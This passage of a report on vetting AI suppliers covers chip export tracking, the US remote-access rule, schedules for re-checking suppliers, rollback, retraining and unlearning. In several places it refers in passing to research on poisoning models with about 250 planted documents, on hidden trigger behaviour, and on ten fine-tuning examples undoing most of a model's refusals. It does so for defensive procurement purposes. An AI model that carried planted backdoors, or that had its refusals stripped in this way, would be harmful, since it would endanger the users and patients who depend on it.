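#### Tracking chips after the sale

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips among the options. A trade group that includes NVIDIA called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it.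 NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

These options would give very different levels of assurance. A company's statement about its own chips is much like a sales agent's annual certification. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill would allow "periodic" inspections, which a dishonest company could prepare for, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The factory studies found only a small difference between announced and surprise visits, but that may not hold here, because a company can rearrange a warehouse in a few days and can't easily change a factory's working conditions that quickly.

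### The rule on remote access

A company in China can rent a server abroad instead of smuggling one. US export controls generally did not prevent this, because the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

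The department's Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule covers exports of advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world, and later transfers of those chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

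"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold. The rule adds together data centers that share their work over a network, so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by spreading the work across several sites.

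Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from a cloud company. A Cayman Islands holding company owns the start-up, and a company in Beijing owns the holding company. The arrangement falls within the rule because the chips score about 15.8 million in total and the ultimate parent is Chinese, even though every chip stays in Singapore. A cloud company that checked only the start-up's address would miss the Chinese parent.

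Now suppose the start-up was independent when it signed the contract, and the Beijing company bought it six months later. The cloud company's initial check would have been correct. But the rule also applies when a data center's use changes after the original export, so the cloud company has a reason to check again who owns its customers. It might ask each large customer to report any change of ownership, then compare the reports with corporate registers.

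Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will also require licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so some details may change.

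Another rule already makes some chip buyers responsible for vetting their own users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, made certain exports to China easier. Among other conditions, the recipient must use "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

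These rules affect honest buyers too. The developer of the doctors' app may have to tell its cloud company who owns the developer, and do so again if a new investor buys control. The developer also has a reason to ask how carefully the cloud company vets its other customers, because a cloud company that breaks the rules could lose access to new chips and then might not have enough capacity for the rest of its customers.

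### The closest fit to anti-bribery vetting

Chip sellers and cloud companies that check their customers do much the same work as a company that vets a sales agent, because both are looking for a person or company that others are trying to hide. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, servers passed through an intermediary to buyers in China, much as money in a bribery scheme passes through an intermediary to an official.

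The law creates similar pressure. US export regulations define "knowledge" much as the FCPA does, so willful blindness is no defense for a seller either. Prosecutors have already brought large cases.

A company pays a sales agent commissions over time and can stop at any payment. A server maker has a harder job because it usually has no similar leverage over a buyer that has paid and taken delivery. A cloud company still controls the machines, so it can cut off a customer whose owner turns out to be a problem.

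The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act model fits less well when the developer checks the cloud company. Ownership registers, audit rights and questions about subleasing can help, since they concern people and firms. Background checks are nearly useless for firmware, where attestation works much better. The developer also has less leverage. Export law gives the cloud company a strong reason to investigate the developer but gives the developer little reason to investigate the cloud company, and changing compute suppliers can be difficult.

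FCPA due diligence still fits compute suppliers better than it fits fine-tuners or data vendors. The most common danger at a fine-tuner may be an honest mistake that no background check would reveal. FCPA methods help with a data vendor's conflicts of interest and subcontractors, but not with finding 250 bad documents in a dataset of millions. Hidden owners and intermediaries are central to the problem in compute, at least for suppliers that must know their customers. The comparison is much less useful to a small developer renting a few servers, because its supplier can demand answers from it but it has no power to do the same.

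## When should a supplier be checked again, and what follows if it fails?

A buyer that can make its suppliers answer questions must still decide when to ask them. The *Resource Guide* recommends updating due diligence "periodically" but gives no interval, and the SL5 draft leaves the interval for suppliers blank. A buyer can check suppliers on fixed dates, in response to events, or through some kind of continuous measurement.

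### Dates, events and constant measurement

Reviews on fixed dates are the easiest to plan, but they take the same amount of work whether or not anything has changed. If a company spends ten hours a year reviewing each of 500 third parties, it needs 5,000 hours, or two and a half people working full time. Quarterly reviews of the same length would take ten people. RMA's *A High Bar for Third Party Risk Management* acknowledges that for banks with thousands of relationships, keeping a complete inventory and regularly reassessing every entry "can feel aspirational".

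Reviews on fixed dates miss changes made between them. Leading AI labs average about two months between model releases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). At that pace, a customer that reviews its model once a year examines about one release in six.

Checking after a trigger puts the effort where something has changed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants couldn't agree how often to update a model of AI risks. They generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update, and that fixed dates alone would mean too few updates in busy periods and wasted work in quiet ones. They weren't discussing suppliers, but the reasoning carries over. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends that organizations start a new audit when a provider announces that it will retire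 a model or redirect requests to another one, or when the model's fingerprint changes. (A fingerprint is a measurable signature that should change when the model does.)

An event can trigger a new check only if someone notices it. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers do not always publish a list of changes when they update the models they host. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors often learn of a change only after the developer has deployed it. The paper mentions an early tool, stampr-AI, that monitors for changed fingerprints so that outsiders rely less on what the company reports.

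An accurate version number can still fail to show that a service has changed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that a model service also includes standing instructions, filters, a document lookup system, and rules for routing each request. A provider could replace a filter without changing the model's name.

Events unrelated to the supplier can trigger a new check. A buyer that accepted a dataset in 2024 had good reason to check it again in 2025, after Souly and colleagues published their study of 250 planted documents, even though the dataset had not changed.

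Continuous monitoring leaves almost no gap between checks of whatever it measures. A server can produce an attestation report each time it starts. For a hosted model, a buyer could send the same 50 prompts every night and run the full acceptance test only when the answers change noticeably. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* suggests a similar mix of light monitoring and fuller tests.

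False alarms may be the main burden of repeated testing. If a nightly comparison has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, the buyer will investigate about 18 false alarms a year. With 20 such comparisons it can expect about one a day, and staff will probably start ignoring them. The buyer should also compare each night's answers with those from the day it accepted the model, because comparing them only with the previous night's could miss a slow decline. Prompting the model will not reveal changes in the provider's ownership, such as a new part-owner.

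### How long a problem lasts

A simple model shows how the timing and quality of reviews interact. Suppose a problem starts at a random time, reviews come every *T* months, and each review has probability *d* of catching the problem, regardless of what earlier reviews found.

On average the problem starts halfway between two reviews, so the first chance to catch it comes after *T*/2 months. The average number of reviews needed is 1/*d*. The buyer therefore waits for another 1/*d* − 1 reviews after the first one, at *T* months each, and the average duration is

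*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

| Time between reviews | Chance that each review catches the problem | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 100% | 6 months |
| A year | 80% | 9 months |
| A year | 20% | 54 months |
| Three months | 50% | 4.5 months |
| A week | 5% | About 4.5 months |

Even a yearly review that catches every problem leaves each one in place for six months on average. A weekly check that misses a problem nearly every time finds it about as quickly, on average, as a moderately reliable quarterly check, which is a good argument for automated checks that cost very little to run.

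When reviews are weak, doubling their chance of success helps slightly more than holding them twice as often. If a yearly review has a 20% chance of success, holding it twice a year cuts the average time a problem lasts from 54 months to 27, while raising the chance to 40% cuts it to 24. Some problems last longer than the average, and with a 20% chance each year, about a third remain after five reviews.

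#### When the supplier hides it the same way every time

The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a problem, which is often false. Suppose there are 100 problems at different suppliers and the first review catches 80. If each problem has an 80% chance of discovery every time, the second review should catch 16 of the remaining 20, and the third about three more.

The other possibility is that 80 of the problems were easy to see and the suppliers hide the other 20 with the same false documents every year. Neither the second review nor the tenth catches any of them. The buyer can't tell after the first review which situation it is in, and a clean second review looks reassuring even though the 20 problems remain.

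In the second situation, the 80 visible problems last six months each. If the 20 hidden ones last five years, until a lawsuit or a journalist exposes them, the average for all 100 is 16.8 months instead of nine.

The Shanghai property case was like this because everyone the institution asked about the second vehicle told the same lie. Repeated hash checks fail in the same way when a dataset was bad from the start, even if nobody is lying.

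Changing the review method can shorten problems more than changing the review dates. Suppose each yearly review also used a source the supplier doesn't control, and so had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden problem. Hidden problems would then last 18 months on average, and the average for all 100 would fall to 8.4 months.

### What banks and AI buyers have as rules

Banks have official advice on when to check a supplier again. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in June 2023, allows monitoring "on a periodic or continuous basis", with more of it for riskier activities. It gives no interval but lists changes to watch for, including changes in the third party's finances, insurance, key staff and agreements with other companies, as well as its use of subcontractors and their location. A bank using this list would have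 had several reasons to check Scale AI again after Meta's investment. However, the list doesn't include the release of a new version of the supplier's product.

The 2023 guidance was still current in early December 2026, but the regulators proposed a replacement in September and plan to withdraw the old text once the new one is final. They later extended the comment deadline to December 16 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

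The draft guidance would leave more to the banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it omits the list of factors for ongoing monitoring, drops the expectation that banks keep an inventory of every third party, and instructs examiners to consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking work. Neither the current guidance nor the draft is binding. The regulators' wish to avoid "check-the-box exercises" is reasonable, but the omitted list was probably the most useful part for anyone deciding when to re-check a supplier.

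*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes that customers keep a due-diligence file on their AI provider and update it whenever the model version changes. The file would record the provider's status under the EU AI Act, its published training summary and its certifications. If a provider released a new model every two months, the customer would update the file six times a year.

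This rule has a better trigger than the bank guidance but requires the wrong evidence. All three entries could stay the same while a new version became much worse at refusing harmful requests. The same book calls a dataset an "experience good", meaning that a buyer can't verify its accuracy from the file alone and learns its quality only by using it. A new version should therefore prompt a new test as well as new paperwork. The bank list is still the better guide to changes at the supplier itself.

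The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification." *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that a major change in the data can lead to a new assessment, and so can a software update, depending on its effects. But if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

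A buyer could use that exception in its contracts. It might agree with its fine-tuner that changing the layout of the app's summaries needs only a short test, but that any new training data needs the full one. The number of new examples would be a poor way to decide which test to run, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten to undo most of a model's refusals.

### A schedule for each kind of supplier

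The schedule below is an inference from the evidence on data vendors, fine-tuners and compute suppliers. No regulator has proposed it, and nobody has tested it.

| Supplier | At every delivery or start | Events that call for a wider check | By the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Compare hashes and provenance records, and read a sample of whatever is new | A new investor or subcontractor, a breach, or a source that withdraws permission | Search for ownership changes every quarter; review the company and audit a random subcontractor every year |
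| Fine-tuner | Run the full acceptance test on every model; if a provider hosts the model, also run a small set of prompts every night | A new base model, a retirement notice, a changed fingerprint, or a new use or language for the product | Write new test prompts every six months; review the company every two years |
| Compute supplier | Request an attestation report | A new owner or site operator, a sublease, or a newly published attack on the chips | Search for ownership changes and ask about subleases every quarter; review the company every year, with a site visit if the buyer is large |

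Ownership gets its own quarterly check because searching a register takes little time. If each search has an 80% chance of revealing a change of owner, the change goes unnoticed for about two months on average instead of nine. The fine-tuner gets the fewest company reviews because its most likely failure is an honest mistake, which only the acceptance test would find.

The last column is mainly for catching events that nobody reports. Suppose a data vendor promptly reports 70% of its new subcontractors, and a yearly review has an 80% chance of finding each of the rest. The review takes an average of nine months to find an unreported subcontractor, so the average delay across all new subcontractors is 30% of nine months, or 2.7 months. The true delay is likely to be longer, because a vendor that doesn't report a subcontractor may also be trying to hide it.

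A small developer could do nearly everything in the second column without its supplier's help, though attestation needs suitable chips. It would probably have to give up the subcontractor audit.

### Quarantine and rollback

A company that drops a corrupt sales agent stops paying the commissions, but if it drops a data vendor, the vendor's data remains in any model already trained on it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that make failures easy to isolate and correct. A carmaker, by contrast, can replace a faulty brake without rebuilding the car.

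The paper distinguishes halting a harm from repairing it. Halting comes first because a buyer may be able to do it within the hour. The buyer takes the suspect artifact and everything built from it out of use, but keeps copies as evidence. It should do this on suspicion, as Meta did when it paused its work with Mercor while reports about the stolen data were still unconfirmed.

The buyer needs a record of which dataset versions went into each model, so that it can tell which models contain the suspect data and quarantine them. *Auditing a Moving Target* also recommends recording which model answered each request. In the doctors' app, that record would identify the patients whose summaries need rereading.

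A buyer will hesitate to switch off its only model. Rollback, or returning to the last version that passed its tests, keeps the product running if the buyer still has that version and it doesn't contain the same fault. If faults last nine months on average and a vendor delivers monthly, the last sound version will often be nine or more deliveries old. A buyer that kept only the latest three would then have no sound version to return to. With reviews as weak as those in the 54-month case, it might need more than four years of old versions.

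For a hosted model, the provider decides how long the old version stays available. *AI Assurance* estimates that providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release. The checklist in *Silent Updates* includes how many days' notice a provider gives and whether the old and new versions overlap. A buyer should find out both before signing a contract. Even then, going back to the old version may only be a temporary fix, since it can have weaknesses that the new one fixed.

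With a compute supplier, the equivalent is to move the work to other servers and change every password and key. The 2023 bank guidance suggests that when a relationship ends, the bank arrange for data to be returned or destroyed and manage any remaining access to its systems. It also says that some of these risks need monitoring after termination. A suspended supplier may still hold patient records, and its own certificate of deletion is weak evidence that the records are gone.

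### Retraining and machine unlearning

The most reliable way to repair a model is to remove the bad data and retrain. That may be affordable for a fine-tuned model, because the buyer can fine-tune the base model again on clean examples.

It is much more expensive for a model that the buyer trained from scratch. Restarting from a copy saved before the bad data came in would usually help little, because developers usually shuffle their training data. If 250 bad documents are scattered at random, the first one appears on average 0.4% of the way through, so the buyer would have to repeat nearly all of the training.

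Keeping a new vendor's data for a separate final stage of training would avoid this. If that stage is a tenth of the training, the buyer has to repeat only that tenth. But no clean training would follow it, and such training might weaken the effect of any planted documents.

Retraining removes only the data the buyer knows to be bad. It does not fix other models that have already trained on the old model's answers.

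Machine unlearning is meant to be cheaper. It adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular data while preserving the model's other abilities. The buyer must first specify what the model should forget. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that the original training data would be the most direct source for specifying this, but developers often disclose only part of it or none. A buyer could supply the files it got from its own data vendor, but probably not the ones the base model's developer used.

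Information supposedly removed from a model can also come back. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which the information returned after researchers trained the model on related material or compressed it by storing its parameters less precisely. A buyer might compress a model to save on server costs and unintentionally restore information it had paid to remove. The paper's own experiments recovered private information from the scores a model gives to possible next words, without further training or access to the model's inner workings.

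*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that current methods are immature. Most of them sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness, and researchers still struggle to guarantee that a model has forgotten anything. Planted behavior may be even harder to remove, because a buyer that doesn't know the trigger phrase can't easily test whether the behavior is gone. If a hospital withdraws permission to use its records, unlearning might reduce the chance of a leak while the buyer retrains, but relying on it alone would be risky.

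### Suppliers that are hard to replace

Most of these remedies are easier with the supplier's help, and suppliers have more reason to help a customer who could leave. The credibility of a customer's threat to leave depends partly on how many other suppliers it could use.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared company shares. One divided by the index gives the number of equally large companies that would produce the same concentration.

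By this measure, the 740 companies with ties in compute and hardware were as concentrated as 18 equal companies, the 1,204 in models as 28, and the 559 in data as 38. Concentration has generally risen since late 2022, even as more companies have joined.

These figures are a rough guide. They count buyers as well as sellers, so not all of the 18 rent out servers. They also count relationships rather than revenue, which Cen and colleagues think is probably more concentrated. The documents cover the large model developers best. Still, the order fits what happened at Scale AI, whose largest customers could find other data vendors within weeks. A developer unhappy with its compute supplier is likely to have fewer alternatives.

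Moving to another supplier's model can also be costly if an application was built around the old model's quirks, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues note. *AI Assurance* describes a typical business application in which one user question may pass through five separate model steps: checking safety, working out what the user wants, rewriting the question, answering it and formatting the answer. Each step needs a new test when the model changes. If each test took 585 prompts, as in the doctors' app, testing all five steps would take 2,925.

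Suppose that switching suppliers would cost a developer $200,000 and that living with the fault would cost $150,000. The developer will stay, and a supplier that can guess these figures has little reason to fix the fault quickly.

Small banks have the same trouble with their "core providers", the companies that run their basic account systems. *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how a supplier's risk becomes a dependency when a bank has no bargaining power. In September 2026, US regulators said that these providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). They proposed supervising the providers more closely. Most small AI buyers have no regulator that would do this for them.

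A buyer that can't threaten to leave may still be able to withhold payment. Company A could have refused to pay its local partner's invoices until it saw supporting detail, and an AI buyer can sign a contract that requires payment for a dataset or model only after the delivery passes the buyer's tests. A data vendor or fine-tuner might well agree to this, but a large cloud company would be unlikely to change its standard terms for a small customer.

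### More testing before first use

If a fault is this hard to remove, it makes sense to spend more on catching it before the buyer uses the artifact. Suppose 2% of a vendor's deliveries contain a fault that requires retraining, which costs $5 million, and an acceptance test catches half of these faults. The test saves an average of $50,000 per delivery (2% × 50% × $5 million). A review that finds the same fault a year later can stop further harm, but the buyer still has to pay for the retraining.

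The saving depends on the cost of the repair. If a fine-tuning job costs $5,000 to repeat, the same test saves only $50 per delivery in retraining. The reason to run it would then be to prevent the harm a bad model could do to patients in the meantime.

Bank regulation offers a precedent for testing before use. Under guidance that US regulators updated in April 2026, a bank should generally validate a risk model before first using it, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. A bank with an urgent need can use the model sooner if it has other safeguards in place. The same approach applies to models from vendors, which the bank should also keep monitoring.

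The guidance is a limited precedent. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026) notes that it excludes generative AI and AI agents, the models most AI buyers care about. The FDIC, one of the regulators, adds that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. But one of the regulators had already told small banks that they didn't have to validate their models every year, so the idea that a test before use can matter more than an annual one isn't unique to AI.

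The argument for shifting effort is strongest for fine-tuners, because each delivery is a new model that the buyer can test in full. It is nearly as strong for data vendors, although sampling will miss rare faults. It is weakest for compute suppliers, where attestation covers the chips and firmware, and most other risks come from changes of owner, staff or location during the contract.

A buyer also shouldn't spend its whole testing budget on acceptance tests. Repeating the same test later will mostly miss what it missed the first time, for the same reason that repeated reviews miss a supplier's hidden problems. A later check is more useful when it uses information that didn't exist at delivery, such as a doctor's complaint about a summary or a newly published attack.
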